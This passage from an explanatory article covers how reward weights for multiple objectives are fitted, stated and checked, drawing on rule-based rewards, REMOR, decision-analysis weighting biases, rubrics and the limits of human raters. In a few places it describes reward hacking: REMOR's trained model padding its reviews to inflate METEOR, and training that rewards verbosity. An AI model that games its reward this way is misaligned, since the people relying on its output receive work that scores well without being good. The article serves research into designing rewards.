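The helpfulness reward comes from an existing reward model that knows nothing about the safety rules. Fitting the weights means minimising the average, over pairs of responses to the same prompt, of

Loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better response)

Suppose a forbidden answer has a helpfulness reward of 3 and a good refusal has 1. If the weighted features add two more points to the refusal than to the forbidden answer, the totals are equal and the loss is 1. If they add three more, the loss falls to 0. The overall size of the weights determines how much the rules count compared with helpfulness.

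The fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. About 300 prompts for each kind of request, with four machine-written responses per prompt, were enough for a low error rate. People labelled only 518 responses, and the researchers used these to improve the yes-or-no questions. The quality of the component scores depended heavily on the model that answered those questions. The largest model was right 94% of the time and the smallest 44%.

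In a blind evaluation by members of the research team, the chatbot trained with this reward avoided unsafe content in 97% of cases and needless refusals in 97%. The corresponding figures for a chatbot trained on human safety ratings were 100% and 85%. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, with 1 for an ideal response, −1 for a disallowed one and evenly spaced values between. These weights generally led to more needless refusals than the fitted ones. But when they multiplied the hand-set weights by ten, the chatbot was about as safe as the one trained on human ratings and refused far less often.

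These weights encode a ranking that the researchers had already written down, so they aren't evidence of what anyone prefers. This also makes them easy to update, since a change of policy requires new rules and another quick fit. The method suits requirements that can be checked with a yes-or-no question, and Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to apply to tasks such as judging an essay. Developers of some later rubrics have experts assign the point values instead of fitting them.

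### Reward models that write critiques

Many newer reward models write a critique of two responses and then name the better one, instead of scoring each component. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared such critiques with ones written by people and found that even strong models gave flawed critiques for 20% to 30% of their correct choices. A critique may thus have little to do with the choice that follows it, whereas a weight is used directly to calculate the reward. When they also rewarded the model for agreeing with the human critiques, its critiques improved and its choices became more accurate.

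Component ratings remain in use as training data. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) trains one model on both ratings of separate attributes and choices between pairs, and ignores any attribute that nobody rated for a given response. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) trains an image generator on pairs of images without combining the attributes, giving it the winner on each attribute as an extra input.

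### REMOR's fitted weights

*REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) trains a language model to write peer reviews of scientific papers. Its reward combines nine scores. Eight measure how many of a review's sentences contain elements such as criticism, praise or suggestions. The ninth, METEOR, measures how closely the review's wording overlaps with the paper's. The researchers fitted the weights to votes in which people compared two reviews of the same paper, using only 130 samples.

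| Component score | Plain fit | Positive weights only | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Examples | −0.74 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Importance and relevance | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Materials and methods | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Praise | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Presentation and reporting | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Results and discussion | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Suggestions and solutions | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
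| METEOR | 1.21 | 8.74 | 8.67 |

The plain fit gave negative weights to criticism and examples, which good reviews are supposed to contain. Taechoyotin and Acuna did not consider this sensible, so they switched to a model that handles tied votes and does not allow negative weights. They rescaled the new weights to add up to nine. Six were zero, so they smoothed the weights, in effect adding 0.01 to each and rescaling again, to keep training from ignoring any aspect. The final weights predicted the votes better than the plain fit, with an F1 score (which combines two kinds of accuracy) of 0.57 compared with 0.43. The new treatment of ties may explain part of the improvement.

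METEOR has 96% of the total weight but contributes about 79% of the average reward for human reviews (0.23 of 0.285), because its values are small, averaging 0.026 for those reviews. The smoothing achieves very little. Criticism is still in the formula but has almost no influence on training, because a review in which every sentence is critical earns only 0.01 more than one with no criticism, the same gain as an increase of 0.0012 in METEOR.

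The rescaling can also do harm because it first shifts all the weights so that the lowest becomes zero. Unlike multiplying all the weights by a positive number, adding the same number to each changes the trade-offs. The shift had no effect on the positive fit, where the lowest weight was already zero. When the researchers applied the rescaling to the plain fit, the weight on criticism went from −0.20 to 0.66, and the F1 score fell from 0.43 to 0.33.

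Taechoyotin and Acuna trained one model with the final weights and another with equal weights, and judged the equal-weight model's reviews to be better. The model with the final weights wrote long, repetitive reviews, and they attribute this to the emphasis on METEOR. A review could get a perfect METEOR score only by including the contents of the whole paper. They did not have independent experts compare the reviews, so their verdict is provisional.

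### Negative weights as errors and as information

A negative weight can be correct even when nobody dislikes what the score measures. Suppose a helpfulness score equals the true quality of an answer plus half a point for every point of verbosity, and the expert cares only about quality. The exact fit is

Overall = 1 × helpfulness − 0.5 × verbosity

The negative weight removes the length bonus hidden in the helpfulness score. If the engineer rules out negative weights, and quality and verbosity vary independently and by the same amount, the best fit gives 0.8 to helpfulness and 0 to verbosity. Each extra point of verbosity then adds 0.4 to the reward, so training will encourage padding. Human raters can cause the same problem through the halo effect, in which their impression of one attribute influences their scores for others.

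In other cases, the negative weight is probably noise. REMOR had 130 samples for nine weights, and signs changed with the fitting method. The weight on criticism was −0.20 in the plain fit but 0.79 in another fit that Taechoyotin and Acuna tried, while the weight on presentation went from 0.05 to −0.24. An engineer can check by refitting the weights on random subsets of the judgements and counting how often each sign changes. Sign changes are more likely when scores overlap, as with minutes and jolts earlier.

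A negative weight may also reflect a quality that nobody scored. In REMOR, voters compared reviews written by people and by AI systems. In one of the paper's comparisons, about 16% of the sentences in human reviews were critical, compared with 5% for an AI system called MAMORX, and MAMORX's METEOR scores were more than twice as high as those of the human reviews. If voters liked the AI reviews for their polish, criticism could get a negative weight because it was more common in the human reviews. Taechoyotin and Acuna suggest instead that people see criticism as a negative. Deciding between these explanations would require showing voters pairs of reviews that differ only in how critical they are. Even if voters prefer the milder review, a journal editor may still want the criticism.

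The same caution applies to large positive weights, because a score may be a poor measure of its objective. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tested whether people who said an attribute of AI responses mattered to them also gave it more weight in their ratings. The coefficient for this relationship was 0.00 when attributes were measured by simple properties of the text, and 0.85 when they were measured by how other participants perceived each AI model. METEOR is also a simple property of the text, so its large weight is weak evidence of how much voters valued relevance.

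### What an expert can check

With fixed weights, the delivery robot's expert can see that one point of smoothness counts as much as four points of speed, and object if that seems wrong. ArmoRM's gate, which has roughly six million parameters, can set different weights for every prompt. She can check the 19 weights for any one prompt, but not for every prompt. If she checks 50 random prompts and finds no bad weights, the share of prompts with bad weights could still be as high as 6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

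Weights from a gate are also harder to interpret, because the gate learns which scores predict people's choices. If the safety score is unreliable for medical questions, the gate may give it a low weight there, even though safety matters a great deal. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much reliability can vary between dimensions. It tested how well the internal representations of existing reward models could sort responses into three levels on each of six dimensions. One of the better models reached 87% accuracy for harmlessness but 52% for correctness.

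*reward-lens* (2026) examined the inner workings of ArmoRM and a single-score reward model. In the single-score model, the preference for one response over another consistently formed about nine tenths of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it formed earlier on average, but where it formed varied widely between pairs of responses. The researchers attribute this to the gate, but the two models also have different base models, so the cause is uncertain.

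An engineer who needs weights that vary can use a separate set for each of a few named cases. Rule-Based Rewards does this by using separate features for the three kinds of response, so a person can read every weight. The delivery robot could have one pair of weights for medical parcels and another for food, so the expert would have two exchange rates to check. The engineer can then test whether a gate predicts the customers' choices on new deliveries better than these two pairs. If it doesn't, the two pairs are the better choice because the expert can read them.

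## Asking experts to state the weights

An engineer can also ask the expert for the weights directly. Decision analysis, a field that helps people choose between options when they have multiple objectives, has several procedures for this. It usually uses weighted sums, but analysts often rescale each feature first, so that the worst value among the options scores 0 and the best scores 1. Each weight is then the amount the total score rises when that feature goes from its worst value to its best.

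### Importance and swings

In direct importance rating, the expert ranks the objectives, gives the most important one 100 points and rates the others relative to it. The engineer then divides each number by the total to get the weights. The engineer asks only about speed and smoothness, not about minutes or jolts.

Swing weighting asks about specific changes instead. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, describes the procedure. Suppose the delivery robot's runs take 6 to 10 minutes with 0 to 2 jolts, and the expert still minds a jolt as much as four extra minutes:

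1. She imagines the worst run, which takes ten minutes and has two jolts.
2. She chooses which feature to change to its best value first. Removing both jolts is worth 4 points on her scale and saving four minutes is worth 2, so she chooses the jolts.
3. She gives the swing in jolts 100 points.
4. She compares the swing in time with it. It is half as valuable, so she gives it 50.
5. The engineer divides both numbers by 150, which gives weights of 1/3 for time and 2/3 for jolts.

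To use these weights in the original reward, the engineer divides each by the range of its objective. The weights become 1/12 per minute and 1/3 per jolt, so a jolt is again worth four minutes.

Now suppose the robot also serves distant buildings, and its runs take 6 to 22 minutes. The swing in time is worth 8 points and the swing in jolts is still worth 4, so the weights become 2/3 for time and 1/3 for jolts. The weights have swapped, although the expert's opinion is the same. In general, when the ranges change,

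New weight ∝ old weight × new range / old range

An expert who gives weights of 1/3 and 2/3 in both cases has made an error. A weight of 1/3 spread over sixteen minutes is only 1/48 per minute. This makes a jolt worth sixteen minutes, so the robot would take a fifteen-minute detour to avoid a single kerb.

### How far people adjust their weights

Von Nitzsch and Weber devised an index of how far people adjust a weight when the range changes. It uses odds, the weight divided by 1 minus the weight:

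Range sensitivity = (new odds − old odds) / (correct odds − old odds)

The index is 0 if the weight stays the same and 1 if it changes as much as it should. The robot's time weight should rise from 1/3 to 2/3, which takes the odds from 0.5 to 2. If the expert raises the weight only to 1/2, the odds are 1 and the index is 0.33.

In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993), people gave weights for the same features over different ranges, using two methods. With both methods, they adjusted the weights too little for the change in range. Monat gives their average index as 0.34, with values from 0.17 to 0.75. The error was smaller when the researchers derived the weights by regression than when people stated the ratios between them.

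Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments that compared direct importance ratings, swing weights and trade-off questions. A trade-off question asks for two options that the expert likes equally. For example, the engineer could ask how long a smooth run can take before it is no better than a six-minute run with one jolt. An answer of ten minutes makes a jolt worth four minutes. Direct ratings ignored the range, while the other two methods reflected it, though less than they should have. The table applies the index values that Monat reports from this study to the robot's longer runs:

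| Method | Range sensitivity | Weight on time | What one jolt is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | 0.33 | 16 minutes |
| Direct importance rating | 0.12 | 0.40 | 12 minutes |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 0.59 | 5.6 minutes |
| Trade-off questions | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.63 | 4.8 to 5.5 minutes |
| Full adjustment | 1 | 0.67 | 4 minutes |

Trade-off questions come closest, but they may have their own bias. Fischer found that they gave the most important feature more weight than the other two methods did, and the experiments can't show which method weighted it correctly.

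### Whose range is it?

An expert who gives the same weights when the range changes may not be careless. Monat reports that Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, concluded that people judge importance by the options they consider plausible in general. Monat also describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron. In five of them, participants' weights showed no sensitivity to the range. The exception used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which participants couldn't relate to anything they knew. The robot's expert may likewise be thinking of every parcel delivery she has seen. Her weights would then be correct for that range, and the engineer would cause the error by applying them to another.

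Monat therefore recommends keeping direct importance ratings and letting the expert choose the range. She names a value she would call terrible and one she would call excellent, and these become 0 and 10 on the scale. His example is a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each, and who must choose between three cars:

| Car | Price | Miles per gallon | Performance | Style |
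|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | $16,100 | 26 | 8 | 7 |
| Saturn | $16,000 | 23 | 5 | 5 |
| Cavalier | $15,900 | 22 | 5 | 4 |

If the price scale runs only from $15,900 to $16,100, the Cavalier wins because a $200 saving outweighs everything else. It scores 7.0 points, against 4.1 for the Saturn and 3.0 for the Accord. (The paper prints 0.3 for the Accord, but its numbers add up to 3.0.) With a range sensitivity of 0.62, the Cavalier still wins by 5.07 to 4.94. On a scale from $12,000 to $20,000, the three prices score between 4.9 and 5.1, and the Accord wins easily.

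Monat tried both methods on 42 students and staff, using similar cars priced around $23,000. With importance weights on ranges the participants had chosen themselves, everyone's results ranked the Accord first and the Saturn above the Cavalier. With swing weights, all but one person's results ranked the Accord first, but six people's ranked the Cavalier above the Saturn. About two thirds of participants preferred giving importance weights. In a similar test with televisions, 100% of the importance weights and 77% of the swing weights gave the ranking Monat expected. In a test with guitars, where few people gave price a high swing weight, the methods did about equally well.

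Monat designed these tests to expose the weakness of swing weighting, with nearly identical prices and a feature that many buyers care about. He also decided which ranking was correct, although a buyer could reasonably prefer saving $100 to having slightly better style and mileage. The difficulty then becomes choosing the range. Participants' "terrible" prices ran from $22,000 to $60,000. If two buyers both give price a weight of 0.3, but one imagines a range of $10,000 and the other $40,000, each dollar counts four times as much for the first buyer. That gap may reflect a real difference in their preferences, or only the different cars they imagined. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than others, but Monat replies that the two had not asked people for their own extremes.

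For the robot, the engineer can avoid part of this problem by telling the expert how many minutes the weights treat as equal to one jolt. An expert who doesn't know whether smoothness deserves 0.6 or 0.7 may see at once that a jolt isn't worth sixteen minutes. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* likewise warns analysts that, with constant weights, the ranking of the options depends on the scoring scales.

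### Splitting an objective into parts

Stated weights also depend on how finely the engineer divides the objectives. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives, described by three, four, five or six features in total. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The effect appeared with several methods, but was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options. The researchers suggest that features come to mind more easily when they are spelled out.

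Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. A simple version of this idea is

Stated weight = equal share + k × (true weight − equal share)

Suppose the expert's true weight on smoothness is 2/3 and k is 0.5, so she adjusts only halfway from equal weights to her true weights. If the engineer asks about speed and smoothness, the equal share is 1/2 and she states 0.58 for smoothness. If he replaces smoothness with jolts, tilting and sharp turns, their combined equal share is 3/4 and her stated weights for them add up to 0.71. He can work out both k and the true weight from the two answers, provided she adjusts by the same proportion each time.

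Warning people about the error does not reliably prevent it. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviewed five studies of splitting. All five found the error, some even after participants had been told to avoid it. One of them, *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008), tested training on local residents and students who weighted objectives for regulating a real lake and river. Some of the students treated the task as an exercise in making their numbers consistent.

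Most of the other experiments used students and hypothetical decisions, so Marttunen and colleagues also examined 61 real environmental and energy applications, with 3 to 51 objectives each. Nearly all the analysts had set weights in stages, first for the main objectives and then for the parts of each. Weighting in stages doesn't solve the problem, because people avoid giving main objectives very high or very low weights. If speed and smoothness each get about half the weight and smoothness has three parts, each part gets about a sixth, however much it matters. The applications seemed to show this kind of distortion, but they didn't support the idea that people weight all objectives equally, so starting from equal shares can't be the whole explanation.

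A single correction for everyone would not work either. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, criticises earlier studies for drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. In her experiment, the average weights showed the usual splitting error, but at least one participant's weights were fully consistent, and for some others, dividing an objective lowered its weight.

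### Numbers that express only an order

Pöyhönen traces many of these errors to the way people choose numbers. They tend to move in even steps from whatever number the method starts with, so the numbers may convey little more than a ranking. One method asks people to give the least important feature 10 points and work upwards. Swing weighting starts at 100 and works down. Pöyhönen gives an example of how one person might answer both:

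| Feature | Points, starting at 10 | Weight | Points, starting at 100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 70 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.29 |
| Second | 40 | 0.29 | 90 | 0.26 |
| Third | 20 | 0.14 | 80 | 0.24 |
| Least important | 10 | 0.07 | 70 | 0.21 |

Both methods put the features in the same order, but the most important feature has seven times the weight of the least important one with the first method and only 1.4 times with the second.

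Asking experts for words instead of numbers doesn't help, because the weights then depend on how the words are converted into numbers. In an experiment with a method that converts phrases into ratios, "strongly more important" meant a ratio of 5 on one scale and 2.33 on another, yet participants chose the phrase about equally often, in 22% and 18% of their answers. With two objectives, the phrase would give the more important one a weight of 0.83 on the first scale and 0.70 on the second.

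Pöyhönen concludes that no method is best and that the analyst should combine several, show people the consequences of their weights and let them revise those weights. In her own test, she found that learning about the methods can reduce the errors, but she calls this result preliminary because the groups were small.

### Do people know the weights they use?

Even a careful expert can only state weights she knows. To test whether people know their weights, researchers collect a person's judgements of many cases, infer the weights by regression and compare them with the weights the person states. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed such studies in 1971 and found that people consistently overestimated how much they relied on minor features and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones.

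Some of this apparent ignorance could come from the way people use numbers. Suppose someone's judgements follow the weights 0.50, 0.29, 0.14 and 0.07, and she knows the order. If she expresses it as 100, 90, 80 and 70, her stated weight is about three times too high for the least important feature and much too low for the most important one, which is the pattern Slovic and Lichtenstein described. Stated weights can also look wrong when a feature varies little across the cases in the study. If all the cases had similar delivery times, time would explain little of the variation in her ratings, and a researcher who compared shares of that variation with her stated weights would wrongly conclude that she cares less about time than she claims.

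More recent research by Adam Morris and colleagues is more favourable to self-reports. They found that people could often describe fairly accurately how they had chosen between options with several attributes. This need not conflict with the earlier finding, since reporting on a choice one has just made is easier than summarising years of professional judgement. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that the result also depends on how researchers measure each attribute.

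The robot's engineer can check his own expert by asking for her weights and having her rate a dozen varied runs. He then uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to calculate how well the order given by her weights agrees with the order given by her ratings. If they disagree, he shows her the runs on which they differ most. She may decide that her weights were wrong, that she rated a run carelessly, or that something the formula leaves out bothered her.

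### When rough weights are good enough

Errors in the weights may not matter much. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that a weighted sum with equal or rough weights often predicts an outcome nearly as well as one with fitted weights. His argument holds only if someone has chosen the right features, knows whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and has put them on a common scale.

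With two features, the mathematics is short. Suppose each run has a score for speed and one for smoothness, with the same spread, and that the correlation between them is r. If the true weights are w₁ and w₂ and the engineer uses v₁ and v₂, the correlation between the true reward and the engineer's is

(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + r(w₁v₂ + w₂v₁)) / √((w₁² + w₂² + 2r w₁w₂) × (v₁² + v₂² + 2r v₁v₂))

Let the true weights be 2/3 and 1/3, and let the engineer use 1/2 for both:

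| Correlation between speed and smoothness | Correlation between the two rewards |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | 0.87 |
| −0.9 | 0.57 |

Equal weights work almost perfectly when runs that score well on one feature tend to score well on the others, and still work well when the features are unrelated. They have no sampling error, so they can be more accurate than weights fitted to a few noisy ratings.

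Dawes was concerned with predicting outcomes for existing cases, such as university applicants, but a policy changes during training to suit the formula that scores it. The robot soon stops making runs that are both slow and jolting, since any positive weights penalise them. After that, it can gain speed only by accepting jolts, so speed and smoothness become strongly negatively correlated, and the results depend on the trade-off that the rough weights get wrong.

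For example, suppose delivery times range from 6 to 22 minutes and jolts from 0 to 2. Scaling each to its range and weighting them equally makes a jolt worth eight minutes instead of the expert's four. If a building can be reached by a smooth seventeen-minute route or a ten-minute route with one jolt, the robot will then choose the smooth route. The expert would rate that route 4.5 and the other 6, so she loses 1.5 points on every delivery to that building, even if the two rewards agreed on nearly all the runs collected before training.

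Equal weights can still be better than poorly fitted ones, and the researchers judged that they were for REMOR's peer reviews. Dawes's argument is therefore a good reason to start with equal weights on a common scale, but it doesn't justify skipping a check of the model's behaviour after training.

### Points in rubrics

Language model developers now use stated weights on a large scale, in the form of rubrics. A rubric lists the criteria for a good response to a particular prompt and gives each a number of points. In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of medical conversations, physicians wrote the criteria and assigned each between −10 and 10 points. A response's score is its total divided by the highest possible total.

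Most such criteria are either met or not met, which reduces the range error. The only swing is from failing to passing, so a physician who assigns points is in effect stating a swing weight. But a response could fail "explains the risks" because of a small omission or a dangerous one, and the points are the same in both cases.

Splitting one criterion into several can still distort the weights. Suppose a patient reports chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for advising emergency care and 10 for a clear explanation. A response with only the advice or only the explanation scores 0.5. If the physician divides the explanation into four criteria worth 5 points each, the advice alone scores 0.33 and the explanation alone scores 0.67. Each 5 may look small next to the 10, but together they make the explanation count twice as much as the emergency advice, although nobody decided that it should.

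The same can happen with default weights. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticises medical benchmarks for using fixed weights, since urgency matters most in an emergency and follow-up matters more in chronic disease. In the paper's own system, a language model scores each part of a medical standard from 1 to 5. The system adds these scores with a default weight of 1 and uses the answer with the highest total as a training example. A dimension with five parts can therefore change the total by 20 points, while one with two parts can change it by 8.

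*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal and colleagues, turned rubrics into a training reward. A language model writes a separate rubric for each prompt and labels criteria with words such as "essential" or "optional", which the developers can convert into numbers. As Pöyhönen's experiment showed with people, the numbers assigned to such words can matter as much as the choice of words. In another version of the method, a judge model reads the rubric and gives one overall score, without explicitly adding up scores for each criterion.

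*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang et al., 2025) also uses no numerical weights. A language model proposes criteria that explain why people preferred one response to another, and revises any that fail to predict the choice. The method then keeps a small set of criteria that overlap as little as possible. With rubrics produced from 70 pairs of responses, an 8-billion-parameter judge chose correctly 80.9% of the time on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. A conventional reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2%. A person can read and edit the criteria, but the judge model sets the trade-offs between them internally. An engineer who wants to know how the judge trades accuracy against clarity has to test it on pairs of responses.

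### Testing stated rubric weights

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, tested weights stated by a language model against weights adjusted to the responses. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote three to five criteria for each of 2,560 prompts and gave each criterion a weight. During training, the model being trained wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a judge model compared every pair on every criterion. Each response thus had a win rate for each criterion, which the method rescales to run from 0 to 1. The data-based weight of a criterion is proportional to

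Spread of its win rates × Σ (1 − its correlation with each other criterion)

This formula can undo splitting. Suppose three criteria have the same spread, but the scores on two of them are always identical and the scores on the third are unrelated to both. The sums are 1, 1 and 2, so the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Together, the two duplicates get the same weight as the third criterion, whereas equal weights would have given them twice its weight.

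The method then combines these weights with the stated ones. On four benchmarks of open-ended writing and conversation, models trained with the combined weights averaged 63.0 out of 100, compared with 60.2 for the stated weights alone, and they did better on all four. How the criteria were combined mattered about as much. MatrixReward gives a response a higher reward for being close to the best results on all criteria and far from the worst. When Shen and colleagues used an ordinary weighted average of the win rates instead, the score fell to 59.8.

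Only one of three published methods that adjust the weights during training did better than a standard method that used the stated weights and scored each response separately. The standard method averaged 54.8, while SAW averaged 57.4, POW3R 53.0 and AMRP 52.2.

The same model acted as judge in training and in the final evaluation, so some of MatrixReward's advantage may be specific to that judge. The adjusted weights also don't come from anyone's preferences. If all eight responses to the chest-pain question advise emergency care equally well, that criterion gets a data-based weight of zero for the group because their scores on it don't differ. That is reasonable for training, but it doesn't mean the advice is unimportant. To find out whether the stated weights were right, researchers would have to compare them with weights fitted to physicians' overall ratings of the same responses.

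## What limits a human rater

Physicians' overall ratings can correct the weights in a rubric only if the ratings are sound. Rating errors unrelated to the features of the run average out as a physician rates more runs. But when errors rise or fall with a feature, least squares adds them to that feature's weight, and more ratings of the same kind don't remove them.

### How many levels people can tell apart

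Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) reviews experiments in which people identified tones, tastes and lines one at a time. It measures the information in their answers in bits. Someone who can sort tones into eight equally common groups without a mistake transmits 3 bits per answer, because 2³ = 8.

In one experiment, Irwin Pollack played tones between 100 and 8,000 hertz, and listeners identified each one by a number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they often made mistakes. A perfect listener would have transmitted 3.8 bits when there were 14 tones. The real listeners levelled off at about 2.5 bits, which corresponds to roughly six tones. Miller calls this ceiling the channel capacity. Across the experiments it ranged from 1.6 bits for the curvature of a line to 3.9 bits for the position of a pointer, or from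 about 3 to 15 levels. The average was 2.6 bits, which is six or seven levels. (People with absolute pitch can name 50 or 60 tones, and Miller admits that he can't explain them.)

The number of tones listeners could identify changed little when the range of frequencies changed by a factor of about 20. If people judge delivery times in the same way, an expert who sees runs of 6 to 22 minutes can sort them into six levels of about 2.7 minutes each, and one who sees runs of 6 to 10 minutes can sort them into six levels of 40 seconds. Widening the range of runs would then improve the weights less than the standard-error formula suggests, because the noise in the ratings would grow too.

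A finer scale doesn't raise the capacity. In an experiment that Harold Hake and Wendell Garner published in 1951, people read the position of a pointer between two marks. In some trials they could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and in others only with the 5, 10, 20 or 50 positions that could occur. According to Miller, the results were so similar that the number of possible answers didn't affect the capacity, which was about 3.25 bits. Daniel and colleagues cite the same experiment to support numerical ratings, saying that people did slightly, though not significantly, better when they could use any number. Their own expert could choose any rating from −1,000 to 1,000. That range contains 2,001 whole numbers, or about 11 bits, but Miller's figures suggest that a rating would convey only two to four bits.

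A scale that is too coarse does lose information. Suppose the delivery robot's expert has a noise of 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10, and the engineer divides the scale into equal categories. Rounding adds an error with a variance of about (category width)²/12:

| Categories | Rounding error | Ratings needed, compared with no rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 points | 1.93 times as many |
| 5 | 0.58 points | 1.33 times as many |
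| 7 | 0.41 points | 1.17 times as many |
| 11 | 0.26 points | 1.07 times as many |

Going from three rating categories to seven greatly reduces how much the expert has to rate, but going beyond seven reduces it only a little more. A more consistent expert would benefit more from a fine scale.

Longer scales are also harder to anchor to concrete examples. *Scaling Issues in Faculty Evaluations* reports that 148 students could give an example of what a point on the scale meant 96.7% of the time with four points, 87.8% with five and 79.3% with ten. These figures don't measure the accuracy of the ratings, but they fit the suggestion by White and colleagues that raters lose track of what each category means when there are too many.

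Anchors, the descriptions or examples that define each rating category, can bias the ratings if the engineer writes them. If he defines "acceptable" as "fourteen minutes without a jolt, or ten minutes with one", he has decided that avoiding a jolt is worth four extra minutes, and the expert's ratings will reflect that decision. It is safer to anchor each category with recordings of runs that the expert has already placed in it.

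An engineer can account for the remaining random error by adding a noise term to the reward model, such as β in Daniel and colleagues' model. With β = 1, a rating of 2 points above average led to a prediction of 1.8 for the same run, but with β = 4 the prediction would be only 1.4, because a single rating from a less consistent expert is weaker evidence. The model assumes the errors average zero, so it can't correct for an expert who consistently rates fast runs too high.

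### Several objectives in one judgement

People transmit more information when things differ in several ways, but they judge each property less precisely. Miller gives the total capacity for three pairs of properties. Dividing it equally between the two gives these approximate figures:

| What people judged | Levels when judged alone | Levels each when judged together |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical position of a dot | 9.5 | 4.9 |
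| Pitch and loudness of a tone | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| Saltiness and sweetness of a drink | 3.7 (saltiness) | 2.2 |

Pollack and Lawrence Ficks varied six properties of a tone, with five values each. Listeners gave a separate answer for each property and transmitted 7.2 bits in total, which is enough to identify about 150 different sounds but equivalent to only 2.3 levels per property.

An overall rating provides much less information than six separate answers. A choice among seven categories contains at most 2.8 bits. If a run varies independently on five objectives, the rating provides on average no more than 0.56 bits about each, which is less than a yes-or-no answer can provide. The engineer can still find the weights by collecting ratings of many runs, but can't learn much about any single run from its overall rating.

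Yes-or-no answers work well as component scores. When Pollack and Ficks varied eight properties of a sound with two values each, listeners transmitted 6.9 of the 8 possible bits. Miller concludes that people can make fairly crude judgements of several things at once, which supports using rubrics whose criteria a response either meets or fails.

Raters are more accurate if they know in advance what to look for. Miller describes an experiment in which people saw a picture briefly and reported one of three attributes. Those who knew beforehand which attribute to report did better than those who learned it afterwards and so had to take in all three. An expert who scores only smoothness on one viewing and only parcel handling on the next should score both more accurately, although she has to watch every run twice.

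### Objectives that depend on each other

A weighted sum lets the expert consider one objective at a time. She can take off 2 points for a jolt, then half a point for each minute. She can't do this when the objectives interact. A jolt may matter more if the parcel is fragile, packing may reduce that difference, and the packing may help only if the lid is closed. To rate the run, she has to consider all four variables at once.

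For *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues asked thirty academics to complete written descriptions of interactions between variables to match a set of bar graphs. The participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and with five variables they did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that four variables are about the limit.

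The puzzles were designed so that nobody could solve them piece by piece, so the result does not mean that a reward can have only four objectives. It does suggest that experts will struggle to rate runs whose objectives interact in complicated ways. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warns that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simpler version of the task that leaves some aspects out. The experiment did not measure this. If an expert copes with the fragile parcels by treating all jolts alike, a weighted sum will fit her ratings very well, and the engineer will see no sign of the interaction she cares about.

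Professionals can also rely on fewer facts in real decisions than in hypothetical ones. In a 1975 study by Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konečni, judges setting bail in hypothetical cases took several facts into account, including the defendant's ties to the area. In real hearings, the amounts mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. The prosecutor may already have considered those ties, so the judges weren't necessarily ignoring them, but the weight on local ties inferred from the hearings would have been very small.

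### An objective the expert overlooks

Suppose the delivery robot sometimes takes a short cut across a lawn. The expert considers this as bad as six extra minutes, so she takes off 3 points whenever she notices. Her eyes are on the parcel, however, and she notices only one crossing in ten. If this happens at random, the weight that least squares finds is, on average,

Inferred weight = share of crossings noticed × true weight = 0.1 × 3 = 0.3

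With more ratings, the estimate converges to 0.3. A robot trained with this weight will cross the lawn whenever doing so saves at least 36 seconds.

An expert who doesn't care about the lawn at all would produce a similar weight, so the engineer can't tell from the ratings alone whether this expert is indifferent or inattentive. The engineer can find out by asking her to watch the lawn and rate a few runs with crossings again. If the ratings drop by about 3 points, the low weight came from inattention. The engineer could also ask her to state a weight, though people have limited knowledge of their own weights.

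He could also display a count of lawn crossings next to the video. She would then be sure to notice them, but a counter for lawns alone may give lawns too much weight, much as extra detail did in Weber and colleagues' experiment. Displaying all the features or none is probably better.

### The halo effect

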